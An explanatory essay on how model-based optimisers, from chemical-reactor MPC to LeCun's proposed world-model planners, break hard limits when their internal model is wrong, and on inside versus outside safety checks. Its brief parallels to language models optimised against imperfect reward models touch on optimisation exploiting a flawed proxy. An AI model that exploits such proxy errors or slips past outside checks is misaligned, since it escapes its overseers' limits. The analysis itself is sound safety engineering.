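# Enforcing hard limits on model-based optimisers when the model is wrong

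## How a model-based optimiser works, and how it breaks a limit it predicts it will keep

A model-based optimiser uses an internal model to predict the results of its possible actions, then chooses the action with the best predicted result. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used such controllers since the 1980s, and engineers later applied them to power grids, power electronics and cars. A model-based optimiser usually works under limits, such as a maximum pressure or a minimum distance to the car ahead. A *hard limit* is a bound that the system must never cross. A *soft constraint* is a bound that it may cross, but the designer adds a penalty for crossing it to the objective.

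The optimiser uses the same model to predict whether an action is profitable and whether it keeps the limits, and no model matches the world exactly. The difference between what the model predicts and what happens is the *model error*. Control engineers call it plant-model mismatch, where the "plant" is whatever the controller acts on, such as a distillation column or a car. If the error is in the wrong direction, the optimiser can break a hard limit that it predicts it will keep, even if its code has no bugs and its arithmetic is exact.

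One remedy is an *outside check*, a mechanism separate from the optimiser that tests, changes or blocks its actions and that the optimiser's objective cannot alter. Control engineers have long studied what such checks guarantee and what assumptions those guarantees require. The same question now arises for language models, which developers train to score well on a *reward model*, a learned and imperfect model of human preferences.

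### The loop of model predictive control

Model predictive control, or MPC, is the standard example of a model-based optimiser. At every time step the controller runs through the same routine:

1. It measures the state of the plant (pressures, temperatures, concentrations), or estimates the state from whatever sensors it has.
2. It uses its model to predict how the state would develop over the next $N$ steps under a candidate sequence of actions.
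3. It searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, among those whose predicted states satisfy every constraint.
4. It applies the first action of that sequence and throws the rest away.
5. At the next time step it measures again and starts over.

Throwing away most of the plan looks wasteful, but by the next step the controller has a fresh measurement, and a plan made from it is usually better than the remainder of the old one. In notation close to that of *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs* (2024), the problem in steps 2 and 3 is

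$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) + V_f(x_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0=\hat{x}, \qquad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k), \qquad h(x_k,u_k)\le 0 \quad (k=0,\dots,N-1).$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $u_k$ is the action at step $k$, and $x_k$ is the predicted state at that step.
- $\hat{x}$ is the current state as the controller has measured or estimated it.
- $f$ is the internal model, which turns a state and an action into the next state.
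- $\ell$ is the stage cost, the cost of one step. In a chemical plant it might be profit with a minus sign.
- $V_f$ is the terminal cost, a stand-in for everything that happens after the horizon $N$ ends.
- $h$ collects the constraints. For a pressure limit of 10 bar, one component of $h$ is the predicted pressure minus 10.

A plan is feasible only if it satisfies the constraints over the whole horizon (*Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control*, 2021). Only the initial state $\hat{x}$ comes from the plant, and every later state is a prediction. The constraint $h(x_k,u_k)\le 0$ therefore restricts predictions, and it restricts the plant only to the extent that the predictions are correct.

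Many plants also have a slower optimiser above the controllers. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, write that this layer, called real-time optimisation, works on a timescale of hours to days, computing the most profitable steady operating point and passing it to the lower-level controllers as a target. The mathematics is simpler because the optimiser solves for a steady state rather than over a horizon, but it depends on the model in the same way.

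### A reactor that heads for 13 bar

As an example, an optimiser sets the feed rate $u$ of a chemical reactor. More feed makes more product, so the objective improves as $u$ increases. In the optimiser's model, the pressure settles at $2u$ bar. The operating limit is 10 bar, and the vessel is rated for 12 bar. The optimiser raises $u$ until the predicted pressure reaches the operating limit, at $u = 5$.

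The real gain, the pressure added per unit of feed, is 2.6 bar, not the 2 bar that the model assumes. The pressure therefore rises towards 13 bar, above both the operating limit and the vessel's rating. When the optimiser chose the feed, the constraint held exactly in the model's prediction, the only place the optimiser could test it.

Feedback from the measured pressure helps, but only after the limit has been broken. Suppose the controller waits for the pressure to settle, then adds the gap between measured and predicted pressure to its next prediction. After the first step the gap is 3 bar, so the controller now needs $2u + 3 \le 10$ and picks $u = 3.5$. The real pressure falls to 9.1 bar. The gap is now only 2.1 bar, so the controller picks $u = 3.95$ and the pressure rises to 10.27 bar. The next two values are 9.92 and 10.02 bar. The pressure converges on exactly 10 bar, which is the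 best possible outcome for the plant's owner, but it first reaches 13 bar and then exceeds the limit on every other step.

Real schemes are more sophisticated than this but behave the same way. *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (2021) simulates several methods that update their model after each step, on a problem where all of them eventually find the plant's true optimum. Two of them violate the plant's constraints on the way, even though every point they apply is feasible according to the updated model.

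How much feedback helps depends on how fast the pressure rises relative to the sampling interval. If the pressure climbs slowly and the controller measures often, it may detect the discrepancy at 10.5 bar and cut the feed. If the pressure settles within one sampling interval, the first measurement that reveals the error also shows the pressure already over the limit. A brief excursion might be acceptable under a soft constraint, because it lets the controller learn the true gain, but a hard limit doesn't allow one.

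### Why the best predicted plan sits on a limit

A prediction can be 30% wrong and do no harm. If somebody had set the feed to $u = 3$ for unrelated reasons, the model would have predicted 6 bar, the vessel would have reached 7.8 bar, and the operators might never have looked into the error. It became dangerous because the optimiser moved the plant to a point where the error was large enough to break the limit.

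When more of something is always better, only a constraint stops an optimiser's search, so the solution lies where that constraint holds with equality. Such a constraint is called *active*. Optimisers routinely reach active constraints in industry, where most objectives include a quantity such as throughput, yield or speed that can be increased only until the process reaches a pressure, temperature or purity limit. Unlike an inactive constraint, an active one has no slack to absorb model error.

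If the gain error is as likely to be positive as negative and the predicted pressure is exactly at the 10 bar limit, the real pressure will exceed the limit half the time, however small the typical error is. A more accurate model makes the violations smaller but not rarer. Making them rarer requires either planning for a pressure below the limit or using something other than the model to enforce it.

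### Why the best of many estimates is usually too good

Even without an active constraint, an optimiser also tends to overestimate the value of the option it chooses. It compares many options and takes the one with the highest estimated value, which tends to be both good and overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it appears even when each estimate is unbiased.

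In the simplest case, $n$ options have the same true value, and their estimation errors are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one). Each estimate is right on average, but the optimiser picks the highest one, whose error is the largest of $n$ random draws. That error averages 0.85 standard deviations for three options and 1.54 for ten, according to tables that *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces from the original paper. An approximation formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives averages of about 2.5 for 100 options, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. The average overestimate grows slowly but without limit as options are added, and an optimiser that searches a continuous range of actions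 on a fast computer can easily evaluate a million candidates.

The general proof is short. Write $\hat v_i$ for the estimate and $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than $i'$, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The option $i'$ does not depend on the estimates, so the last expression averages to zero if the estimates are unbiased. The expected overestimate of the winner is therefore zero or more, even if the errors are not normal. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for decisions that minimise an average cost over a data sample, using Jensen's inequality, which implies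 that the expected value of a minimum is never higher than the minimum of the expected values.

Identical options are close to the worst case. If one option is clearly better than the others, the optimiser will usually pick it because it is better, not because its estimate is too high. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and at a spacing of two standard deviations it falls to 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*; the 2006 paper gave much smaller ones (0.22 and 0.05) because of a simulation mistake. Shared errors also weaken the effect, because an error that raises every estimate equally does not change the ranking. A physical model's estimates for neighbouring actions share much of their error, so the figure for a million independent options overstates the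 effect for a million nearby feed rates.

This disappointment costs money, but the same selection applied to a constraint is a safety problem. Suppose the reactor's optimiser can choose among ten operating recipes that would all really peak at 11 bar, and the model's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 1 bar. Any given recipe has only a 16% chance of passing, meaning that the model predicts a peak of 10 bar or less. But the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 82%, and with thirty recipes it is over 99%. The optimiser then runs a recipe that passed, and the pressure reaches 11 bar.

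A recipe that passes this way also exceeds its predicted peak by more than the typical error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies language-model systems that test changes to themselves and keep the ones that seem to help, works out the equivalent case. A change makes the system worse by an amount $e$, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of $e$, and the system accepts the change only if it measures as an improvement. The error averages zero over all measurements but about $1.53e$ over the accepted changes. In the reactor, the recipes that pass have an average predicted peak of about 9.5 bar, which is under the limit, but a real peak of 11 bar.

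### Good fit on past data does not settle the matter

Two papers from 2026 suggest that getting a better model and testing it properly on unseen data helps less than one would hope.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines decisions such as which city to send a refugee to, where the planner fits a model of employment outcomes and then optimises the assignment against it. In a synthetic version of this problem, closely matched to the real one except that no assignment could do better than a random one, the model-based method still reported employment gains of around 60%. The paper also gives examples in which the false gains persist even though the model is accurate on held-out data, the past assignments were random, and a separately trained model does the evaluation. This happens because systematic errors can be small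 on the historical data but large on the cases that the optimised policy produces. Those cases are *off-distribution*, meaning unlike the data used to train or test the model.

Dake and colleagues ruled out even that explanation. They simulated a plant that makes vinyl acetate, with a single, well-defined economic optimum, and trained neural-network models on data covering the whole range over which the optimiser would later search, so the models never had to extrapolate. Some models kept the known mass balances and learned only the reaction rates, while others learned the reactor's entire behaviour from data. A practitioner would have approved both kinds, because the first predicted held-out concentrations to within about 2%, the second to within about 5%, and 20 training runs from different random starting points gave nearly identical predictions.

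In the worst cases, the operating points the optimiser then found lost just over 30% of the achievable profit with the partly physical models and over 50% with the fully learned ones. The plant has one optimum, but most of the models had several. This happened with noise-free data too, so random errors like those in Smith and Winkler's examples cannot fully explain it. Only the models trained on direct measurements of the reaction rates reliably recovered the true optimum, and a real plant would not have those measurements.

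The percentages warrant some caution because they are worst cases from a simulated plant, where profit at the optimum was only 7.4% of revenue (a typical margin for commodity chemicals, according to Dake and colleagues). At that margin, a 1% error in predicted revenue is about 14% of profit. The experiment also had no active safety constraint, by design, so it measured lost money, not broken limits. Even so, it seems to show that a low validation error does not guarantee that the model is accurate at the point an optimiser will pick. Validation averages the error over many points, but the optimiser's result depends on the error at one point, selected because its predicted value is exceptional.

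### Three places where the model can be wrong

So far, "model" has covered the dynamics $f$, the state estimate $\hat{x}$ and the objective ($\ell$ together with $V_f$). Each of these three can fail separately.

An error in the **dynamics** is the reactor's problem. For linear systems there is a convenient way to write it, which *Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025) uses. The real plant follows $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the next state depends on the current state and action, and $w_t$ is an outside disturbance. The controller works with slightly wrong matrices. Write $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ for the real matrices minus the ones it uses. Everything that its one-step prediction misses then fits into a single term $d_t$, which the designer can treat as if it were all outside disturbance:

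$$d_t = w_t + \Delta_A x_t + \Delta_B u_t.$$

The last two terms depend on the state and the action, and the optimiser picks the action, so model error, unlike an external disturbance, depends partly on what the optimiser does. In the reactor the corresponding term is $0.6u$, which grows from 1.2 bar at a feed rate of 2 to 3 bar at a feed rate of 5. Any bound the designer sets on $d_t$ in advance therefore also assumes something about where the optimiser will take the plant. The same paper notes that fixed limits on the state cannot provide such a bound in advance if the state may leave those limits.

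An error in the **state estimate** can make the optimiser break a limit even when the model's dynamics are perfect. Suppose the gain really is 2 and the pressure gauge reads 8 bar, but the vessel is at 9. The optimiser adds one unit of feed, predicts 10 bar and gets 11. Feedback does not correct the error, because the gauge now reads 10, as predicted. Unlike a wrong gain, a constant gauge error produces no gap between prediction and measurement.

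State-estimation error also affects how designers write the limit. In a pointing-control example, *Designing MPC controllers by reverse-engineering existing LTI controllers* (2011) softens the limit on an angle with a heavy quadratic penalty, because a strict limit could leave the optimiser with no feasible plan when the state estimate is imperfect. The softened limit resulted in small violations.

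An error in the **objective** can make the optimiser do the wrong thing even when it predicts every pressure correctly. For example, the formula for profit may leave out wear on the catalyst. Such an error does not break a pressure limit by itself, but it does affect how strongly the optimiser pushes towards or away from the limit. If the limit exists only as a penalty in the objective, an error in the size of the penalty can directly cause a violation. Comparing predicted with measured states will not reveal an error in the objective. When a language model is trained against a reward model, the learned score is the objective, so most of the problems come from errors in that score.

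### Inside the optimiser or outside it

A designer can put the reactor's limit *inside* the optimiser, as a component of $h$ or as a penalty in $\ell$, perhaps with a safety margin for model error. The optimiser then plans around the limit in advance, which is efficient and avoids an abrupt stop. But it checks whether a plan complies using its own predictions, so every error described above applies to the limit as well.

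The limit can also go *outside* the optimiser, in a separate mechanism that has final control over what reaches the plant. A switch that cuts the feed when its own gauge shows 11 bar is about the simplest example. It needs no estimate of the reactor's gain, and the optimiser cannot trade it off against production. However, it is crude, because it acts late and stops production.

An outside check can itself rely on a model. *A Safe Control Architecture Based on a Model Predictive Control Supervisor* (2022) describes a supervisor for a self-driving car, separate from the controller that drives, which predicts whether the car is about to violate a constraint. The supervisor uses a simplified linear model of the vehicle, so it also has a plant-model mismatch, which its designers cover with a bounded disturbance set that they determine by experiment. A check can also share parts with the optimiser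 it guards against. If the switch on the reactor uses the gauge that is 1 bar low, it cuts the feed at 12 bar instead of 11, when the vessel is already at its rating.

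## Limits placed inside the optimiser

A designer can write a limit into the optimisation problem in several ways. These differ in how much they reduce production and in what the controller does once something goes wrong, but all restrict the plant only through the model's predictions.

### When no plan satisfies a hard constraint

The most direct way is to require $h(x_k,u_k)\le 0$ at every predicted step, as in the control loop above. The optimiser then rejects every plan it predicts will cross the limit, however profitable. In the reactor, this constraint stopped the feed at 5.

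A strict limit causes trouble when no plan can satisfy it. Suppose a disturbance has pushed the pressure to 10.8 bar, and even with the feed valve shut the pressure falls by only 0.5 bar per step. The constraint at step $k=0$ applies to the pressure just measured, which no action can change. Dropping that constraint doesn't help, because the lowest pressure the reactor can reach by the next step is 10.3 bar, still above the limit. The solver reports that the problem is infeasible and returns no action, so the reactor has no working controller while the pressure is too high, even though shutting the valve is clearly the right action. *Relaxed barrier function based model predictive control with hard input constraints* (Castroviejo-Fernandez and Leung, 2025) lists unforeseen disturbances, sensor noise and imperfectly solved optimisation problems as ways a plant can reach such a state.

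Engineers therefore treat limits on actions differently from limits on measured quantities. The optimiser chooses the valve position itself, so it can respect a limit on the valve whatever state the reactor is in, but whether it can respect a limit on the pressure depends on the plant. Industrial controllers commonly keep the input limits hard and soften the output limits, and Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Offset-free model predictive control*, do the same so that their controller always has a feasible plan. This is slightly awkward for safety, because the limits that stay strict are mostly ones that the hardware would enforce anyway (a valve cannot open beyond 100%), while exceeding the pressure limit only adds a penalty to the optimiser's objective.

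### Slack variables and exact penalties

To soften a constraint, the designer adds a *slack variable* $s_k$, the amount by which the plan may exceed the limit at step $k$, and charges for it in the objective:

$$\min \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \big(\ell(x_k,u_k) + w\,s_k\big) + V_f(x_N) \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_k,u_k)\le s_k,\; s_k \ge 0.$$

Because slack is penalised, $s_k$ equals the predicted excess, or zero if there is none. The problem now has a solution at 10.8 bar. With a large weight $w$, the optimal plan is the one that brings the pressure down fastest.

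The size of $w$ determines whether the optimiser respects the limit. Suppose each unit of feed earns one unit of profit and, in the model, adds 2 bar. Exceeding the limit by 1 bar then earns half a unit. If $w$ is above 0.5, the penalty for crossing the limit is larger than the profit, and the optimiser picks $u=5$, as it would with a hard constraint. Such a penalty is called *exact*. It gives the hard-constrained solution whenever one exists and allows a violation only when none does. If $w$ is below 0.5, the optimiser raises the feed as far as the pump allows. The threshold also depends on how much profit the feed earns. With $w=1$ the limit holds today, but if the product's price triples, a bar of excess pressure earns 1.5 units and the limit no longer restrains the optimiser.

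A quadratic penalty, $w s_k^2$, is smoother and easier for many solvers, but it isn't exact. A very small excess incurs almost no penalty, so the optimiser always exceeds the limit slightly. In the reactor the excess is $1/(4w)$ bar, which is 0.25 bar for $w=1$ and 0.025 bar for $w=10$.

Castroviejo-Fernandez and Leung use a different kind of penalty, a *relaxed barrier*. An ordinary logarithmic barrier adds a penalty of $-\ln s$, where $s$ is the remaining distance to the limit, so the penalty goes to infinity as the plan approaches the limit. The relaxed version switches to a quadratic once $s$ falls below a small number $\delta$, which keeps the penalty finite even beyond the limit. In its basic form with $\delta = 0.1$, the penalty is 2.3 at a distance of 0.1 inside the limit, 3.8 on the limit and 26.3 at a distance of 0.5 outside it. An earlier scheme also relaxed the actuator limits,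 so it could generate arbitrarily large inputs. The hardware then had to clip them, which can degrade performance or destabilise the loop. Castroviejo-Fernandez and Leung keep the input limits hard and relax only the state limits. For a linear plant, they prove that the state still converges to its target from a known set of starting points, though it may violate the state limits on the way.

Softening the limit does not help when the model's gain is wrong. At $u=5$ the model predicts 10 bar, so the predicted slack is zero and the optimiser incurs no penalty, while the vessel actually reaches 13 bar. Softening ensures that the optimiser can still return a plan, but a designer worried about model error needs a margin.

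### Tightening the limit by a margin

*Robust* predictive control requires a plan to satisfy the constraint for every model in some set, not just for the best estimate. Suppose engineers believe that the reactor's gain lies between 1.6 and 2.4 bar per unit of feed. The worst case is 2.4, so the optimiser must keep $2.4u \le 10$, which allows a feed of at most 4.17, about 17% less than the 5 units it would otherwise have chosen. If the gain is actually 2, the vessel runs at 8.3 bar, and the plant gives up production that the limit would have allowed because nobody knew the gain in advance.

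The real gain in the example is 2.6, outside the believed range, and the pressure reaches 10.8 bar. This is a good deal better than 13 bar, and it is under the vessel's rating of 12, but it still breaks the operating limit. The margin needed depends entirely on the highest gain the engineers are willing to consider:

| Highest gain assumed (bar per unit) | Maximum feed | Feed given up | Pressure if the real gain is 2.6 |
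|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5.00 | 0% | 13.0 bar |
| 2.4 | 4.17 | 17% | 10.8 bar |
| 2.6 | 3.85 | 23% | 10.0 bar |
| 3.0 | 3.33 | 33% | 8.7 bar |

The tightened constraint is active too, so the optimiser sits at exactly 4.17, with nothing in reserve for a gain of 2.5.

A margin for the worst case over a long horizon can become very large, because errors accumulate from step to step. *Tube-based* control reduces the margin by accounting for future feedback. The designer splits each action into a planned part and a correction proportional to the gap between the real state and the planned one. Suppose model error and disturbances together add at most 0.2 bar per step to that gap, and the correction halves the existing gap. A gap of $g$ then becomes at most $0.5g + 0.2$ after one step, so a gap that starts at zero never exceeds 0.4 bar. The real pressure stays inside a "tube" of half-width 0.4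 bar around the plan, so the planned pressure can go up to 9.6 bar. Without the correction, the gap could reach 2 bar after ten steps in a vessel where the errors add up.

If the first plan is feasible and the per-step error always stays within its bound, the plant is guaranteed to keep the limit at every step. With a suitably designed terminal constraint, the optimiser will also always find another feasible plan (*recursive feasibility*). But if the error is 0.3 bar per step instead of 0.2, the tube is 0.6 bar wide on each side and the pressure can reach 10.2 bar.

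The bound is also hard to justify from data, because the error depends partly on where the optimiser moves the plant. Measurements at feeds of 2 to 3 are little help in estimating the gain at 4.17.

### What a wrong model does to stability

Ordinary predictive control, with no margin and no model of its own errors, often works well on plants that its model describes rather badly. Until recently the theory accounted for only part of this. Earlier results guaranteed that the state would end up somewhere near its target, in a region that grows with the mismatch. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Beyond inherent robustness*, prove that under certain conditions the state converges to the target itself, and exponentially fast, although the model is wrong:

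- The cost is quadratic in the distance from the target and in the size of the input.
- The dynamics are continuously differentiable.
- The target remains a steady state of the plant whatever the model error is.
- The terminal cost and terminal constraint satisfy the standard assumptions for stability.
- The model error is small enough.

The argument follows the optimal predicted cost $V(x)$ from one step to the next. With a perfect model, it falls at each step by at least $a|x|^2$, where $|x|$ is the distance from the target and $a$ is a positive constant. Model error, with size $|\theta|$, can add to the cost. Under the conditions above, what it adds also shrinks with the square of the distance:

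$$V(x^+) \;\le\; V(x) - a|x|^2 + \sigma(|\theta|)\,|x|^2.$$

The function $\sigma$ is zero for a perfect model and increases with the error. As long as $\sigma(|\theta|) < a$, the cost falls at every step until the state reaches the target. If the error did not vanish at the target, it would eventually outweigh the $a|x|^2$ term, and the state would stop some distance away. Differentiability matters for a similar reason. One counterexample from the same paper has dynamics with a square root, which is infinitely steep at the target, and a gain error of 10% keeps the state at a distance of 0.1 indefinitely.

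A storage tank meets the third condition because its level stays constant when nothing flows in or out, no matter how wrong the model's value for the pump's gain is, but the reactor does not, because an error in its gain changes the pressure at which it settles.

Kuntz and Rawlings work through an example that could describe such a tank. The level $x$, measured from its target, follows $x^+ = x + (1+\theta)u$. The model assumes $\theta = 0$, and the controller looks two steps ahead and makes no allowance for model error. Near the target it applies $u = -\tfrac{3}{5}x$. The level still converges for every $\theta$ between $-1$ and $7/3$, so the real gain can be anything from just above zero to about 3.3 times what the model assumes.

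The theorem covers limits on the input and a terminal constraint on the last predicted state, but no limits on the levels the tank passes through. With $\theta = 2$, well inside the stable range, a tank that starts 1 m below its target goes to 0.8 m above it at the next step, then 0.64 m below, then 0.51 m above, and so on towards the target. If the rim is 0.5 m above the target, the tank overflows at the first step and again at the third. The theorem also guarantees only that a sufficiently small error is harmless, with no general figure for how small. With several inputs, the tolerable error may be very small. Kuntz and Rawlings cite linear plants, constructed for the purpose, in which an arbitrarily small gain error destabilises the loop.

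For plants like the reactor, whose steady state moves, engineers add a fictitious disturbance to the model and estimate it from measurements, which shifts the model's steady state to match the plant's. This is called *offset-free* control. The reactor's controller used a simple form of it earlier when it added the measured pressure gap to the next prediction. Practitioners had used nonlinear versions for more than twenty years on the assumption that they were stable. Kuntz and Rawlings give what they describe as the first general stability results, which hold when the mismatch is sufficiently small and the estimator satisfies a certain condition. They do not know whether two standard nonlinear estimators satisfy it.

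The output limits in that design are soft, with an exact penalty, and the steady-state target must lie strictly inside them by a *back-off*. The back-off preserves the stability proof, unlike the margin in robust control, which allows for model error. If the target lay exactly on the limit, a small excess $e$ would add a penalty proportional to $e$, while the terminal cost could fall only by an amount proportional to $e^2$. For a small enough $e$ the penalty is larger, and the standard stability argument fails. Any positive back-off repairs the proof, and its size is not tied to the size of the model error. As a result, the pressure settles at its set point but may exceed the limit on the way there.

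### Correcting the constraints from plant measurements

Real-time optimisation, the slower layer that chooses the steady operating point, can use measurements more directly. Instead of trying to find the right model, *modifier adaptation* keeps the wrong one and corrects its constraints at the current operating point. Write $g$ for the constraint that the model predicts, $g_p$ for the plant's own, and $u_k$ for the current inputs. The next optimisation uses

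$$g(u) + \varepsilon_k + \lambda_k (u-u_k) \le 0, \qquad \varepsilon_k = g_p(u_k)-g(u_k), \qquad \lambda_k = g_p'(u_k)-g'(u_k).$$

The first modifier, $\varepsilon_k$, corrects the constraint's value, and the second, $\lambda_k$, corrects its slope. A separate correction adjusts the objective's slope. At $u_k$ the corrected problem therefore matches the plant's constraint values and the slopes of its constraints and objective. If the iterations converge, they converge to a point that satisfies the plant's constraints and its first-order conditions for an optimum, even though the model is still wrong everywhere else.

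In the reactor, the first step at $u=5$ gives $\varepsilon = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.6$. The corrected prediction is $2u + 3 + 0.6(u-5) = 2.6u$, which equals the true pressure, and the next feed is 3.85. The slope correction removes the oscillation around the limit but does not prevent the first excursion to 13 bar, because the plant had to run at $u=5$ before anyone could measure the error there.

Starting from a cautious feed avoids that first excursion but may not avoid later ones. Suppose the real pressure is $2u + 0.12u^2$, which also gives 13 bar at a feed of 5 but rises faster at high feeds than at low ones. The engineers start at $u=3$, where the pressure is 7.08 bar, well below the limit, and measure its value and slope perfectly. The corrected model matches the plant at that feed but underestimates the pressure at higher ones, so it allows a feed of 4.07, where the real pressure is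 10.14 bar, slightly over the limit.

Measuring the slope is difficult because it takes at least two operating points. If the pressure readings have random errors of 0.1 bar and the engineers change the feed by 0.1, the estimated slope has a typical error of 1.4 bar per unit, more than half of the slope. Changing the feed by a whole unit reduces the error to 0.14 but moves the pressure by 2.6 bar, and there may not be that much room near the limit.

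The usual remedy is to take only part of each step. Suppose the reactor has a constant gain of 2.6, and the engineers start at $u=3$ and correct only the value. A full step takes the feed to 4.1 and the pressure to 10.66 bar. If they move only halfway each time, the pressures are 9.23, 9.73 and 9.91 bar, approaching 10 from below. In this reactor, half steps from a safe starting point are safe for any constant gain up to 4, so the engineers need only an upper bound on the gain, not its exact value. More general schemes for keeping every intermediate point feasible also require an upper bound on how quickly each constraint can change with the inputs.

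### LeCun's guardrail costs

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, proposes an architecture for general AI systems that he notes is identical to model predictive control. A perception module encodes the state of the world, a learned *world model* predicts how that state would change under a sequence of actions, and a search finds the sequence with the lowest total cost. The total combines a task cost, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, with *guardrail costs*, which LeCun describes as immutable terms that ensure safety. The guardrail costs apply to every state in the predicted trajectory, so that a plan cannot reach the goal by passing through dangerous states.

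The proposal has changed little since then. LeCun's slides for *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, contain the same diagram with the label "Guardrail objectives implement safety constraints" (LeCun, 2026). LeCun is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

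LeCun's safety argument starts by comparing planners with large language models. A language model's behaviour depends on its training examples, and developers can never cover every prompt. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes a long tail of questions on which a system that had seemed very capable suddenly produces nonsense. A planner, he argues, checks each new plan against its guardrails, even in situations nobody foresaw. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he describes such systems as controllable and safe "by design", not by fine-tuning. In a July 2025 discussion published as *Steering the future of AI* (Digital Watch, 2025), he makes the stronger claim that the system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails" and is therefore safe by construction.

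At Brown, LeCun argued that agents that can't predict the consequences of their actions might be dangerous, and a control engineer would probably agree. A controller that plans ahead can slow down before a bend, while one that reacts only to its present state may brake too late.

But "subject to the guardrails" can mean either soft or strict constraints. In the diagrams, the guardrails are costs that the search minimises together with the task cost. A finite cost is a soft constraint, so a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh it, as the tripled product price did in the reactor. If the guardrails are instead strict constraints, the designers must decide what the system does when it can find no plan that satisfies them. A robot arm might stop moving, but a car on a motorway has no equally simple option. The slides do not specify which kind of constraint is meant, or how large the weights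 should be.

### A guardrail on predicted states

Guardrails in any form take the world model's predictions as input. If the reactor's optimiser had a guardrail cost on pressures above 10 bar, that cost would be zero at $u=5$, and the vessel would still go to 13 bar. The construction guarantees only that the chosen plan has a low *predicted* guardrail cost. The search also favours plans whose danger the model underestimates, for the same reason that it favours plans whose profits the model overestimates.

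A learned world model adds a difficulty that the reactor lacks. LeCun's preferred design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract representation rather than pixels or sensor readings, and it learns to leave out details that are irrelevant or unpredictable. This may well improve its predictions, but a guardrail can penalise only what the representation still contains. If training has removed the difference between an open doorway and a clean glass door, no cost computed from the representation can keep a robot from walking into the glass. In his hierarchical version, the upper levels plan further ahead with even less detail, so their guardrails have less information to use.

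LeCun does not claim that the model will always be right. Like any predictive controller, his system can observe what happened and plan again, which helps if it detects the error before harm occurs. His 2024 slides also account for uncertainty by letting the model make a range of plausible predictions, and the system can plan for the worst case among them. This amounts to constraint tightening with a learned set of possibilities. Like the range from 1.6 to 2.4, the set protects against the outcomes it includes, but the guarantee fails if the actual outcome lies outside it.

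In the conversation with Manyika he adds that future systems should predict how reliable their own predictions are. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the system should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. He is talking about curiosity and scientific experiments, where this is good advice, but on the reactor it would mean running at a feed of 5 to find out what the gain is. Near a limit, a cautious planner could instead use the reliability estimates to avoid any action whose result it cannot predict well. A safe version of the architecture would need a rule for when to explore and when to hold back, and that rule cannot rest entirely on the model's own estimate of its reliability.

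There is also little evidence so far that guardrails work. The 2026 slides report robots planning with learned world models, but the planning diagram for one of these models, DINO-World Model, has only one cost, the distance between the predicted final state and the target. It has no guardrail cost, so success at such tasks does not test guardrails.

### Specifying the guardrail itself

Even with a perfect world model, designers would still have to decide what the guardrail costs should be. LeCun's 2022 paper, which first set out the architecture, mentions cost terms for safety guardrails but doesn't specify their content, as the online essay *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out. One commenter on the essay objected that the paper ignores the known difficulties of specifying human values. Another asked how a designer could reliably identify anything, let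 alone human beings, inside a learned model whose internal representation may be unreadable and keep changing.

The guardrail is easy to define for the reactor because a gauge measures the pressure, which only has to be compared with 10. For a household robot, the guardrail might be "do not injure anyone", but its input is a long vector of learned features, none of which represents an injury. LeCun's insistence that guardrails be immutable adds a difficulty. If the world model keeps learning, the meaning of its features can drift, and a fixed formula then no longer enforces the same limit.

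The essay is fairly optimistic that developers could inspect a plan for catastrophic states before the system acts, because the system plans explicitly. They would have to be able to interpret the representation, which one commenter thought extraordinarily hard, though harder still in other approaches. The inspection would also rely on the same predictions as the guardrail, so it could catch a badly specified cost function but not a wrong forecast.

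LeCun acknowledged the gap in the 2025 discussion. He said that designing or training the objectives and guardrails so that the system does nothing intrinsically dangerous is an unsolved problem, but not an infeasible one. He compared the eventual risk to that of a jetliner blowing up, which is tiny because engineers have spent decades refining engines and airframes. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, replied that aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries. LeCun answered that medical and driving systems also need testing and official approval before deployment. The comparison seems reasonable as a hope about where decades of engineering might lead, but it fits poorly with "safe by construction", since jetliners became safe largely through testing and accident investigations.

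LeCun describes guardrails that developers would "design or train". For harms that can't be measured directly, they would more likely train them, by collecting examples of harmful and harmless situations and fitting a model that scores new ones. The planner would then search many candidate plans for one that scores well on the task and low on predicted harm. Errors in the harm model would matter most for plans unlike its training examples, and a planner that can invent new ways to do a task will keep producing such plans.

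## Independent limits on measured quantities in industrial plants

Chemical plants normally protect a pressure vessel with several mechanisms that are simpler than the optimiser and sit between its decisions and the equipment. The last of these, an automatic shutdown, works from a measurement alone. The mechanisms require far less knowledge of the reactor than the optimiser does, but each still depends on a few facts about the plant and on someone maintaining it.

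### From set-point to shut-off valve

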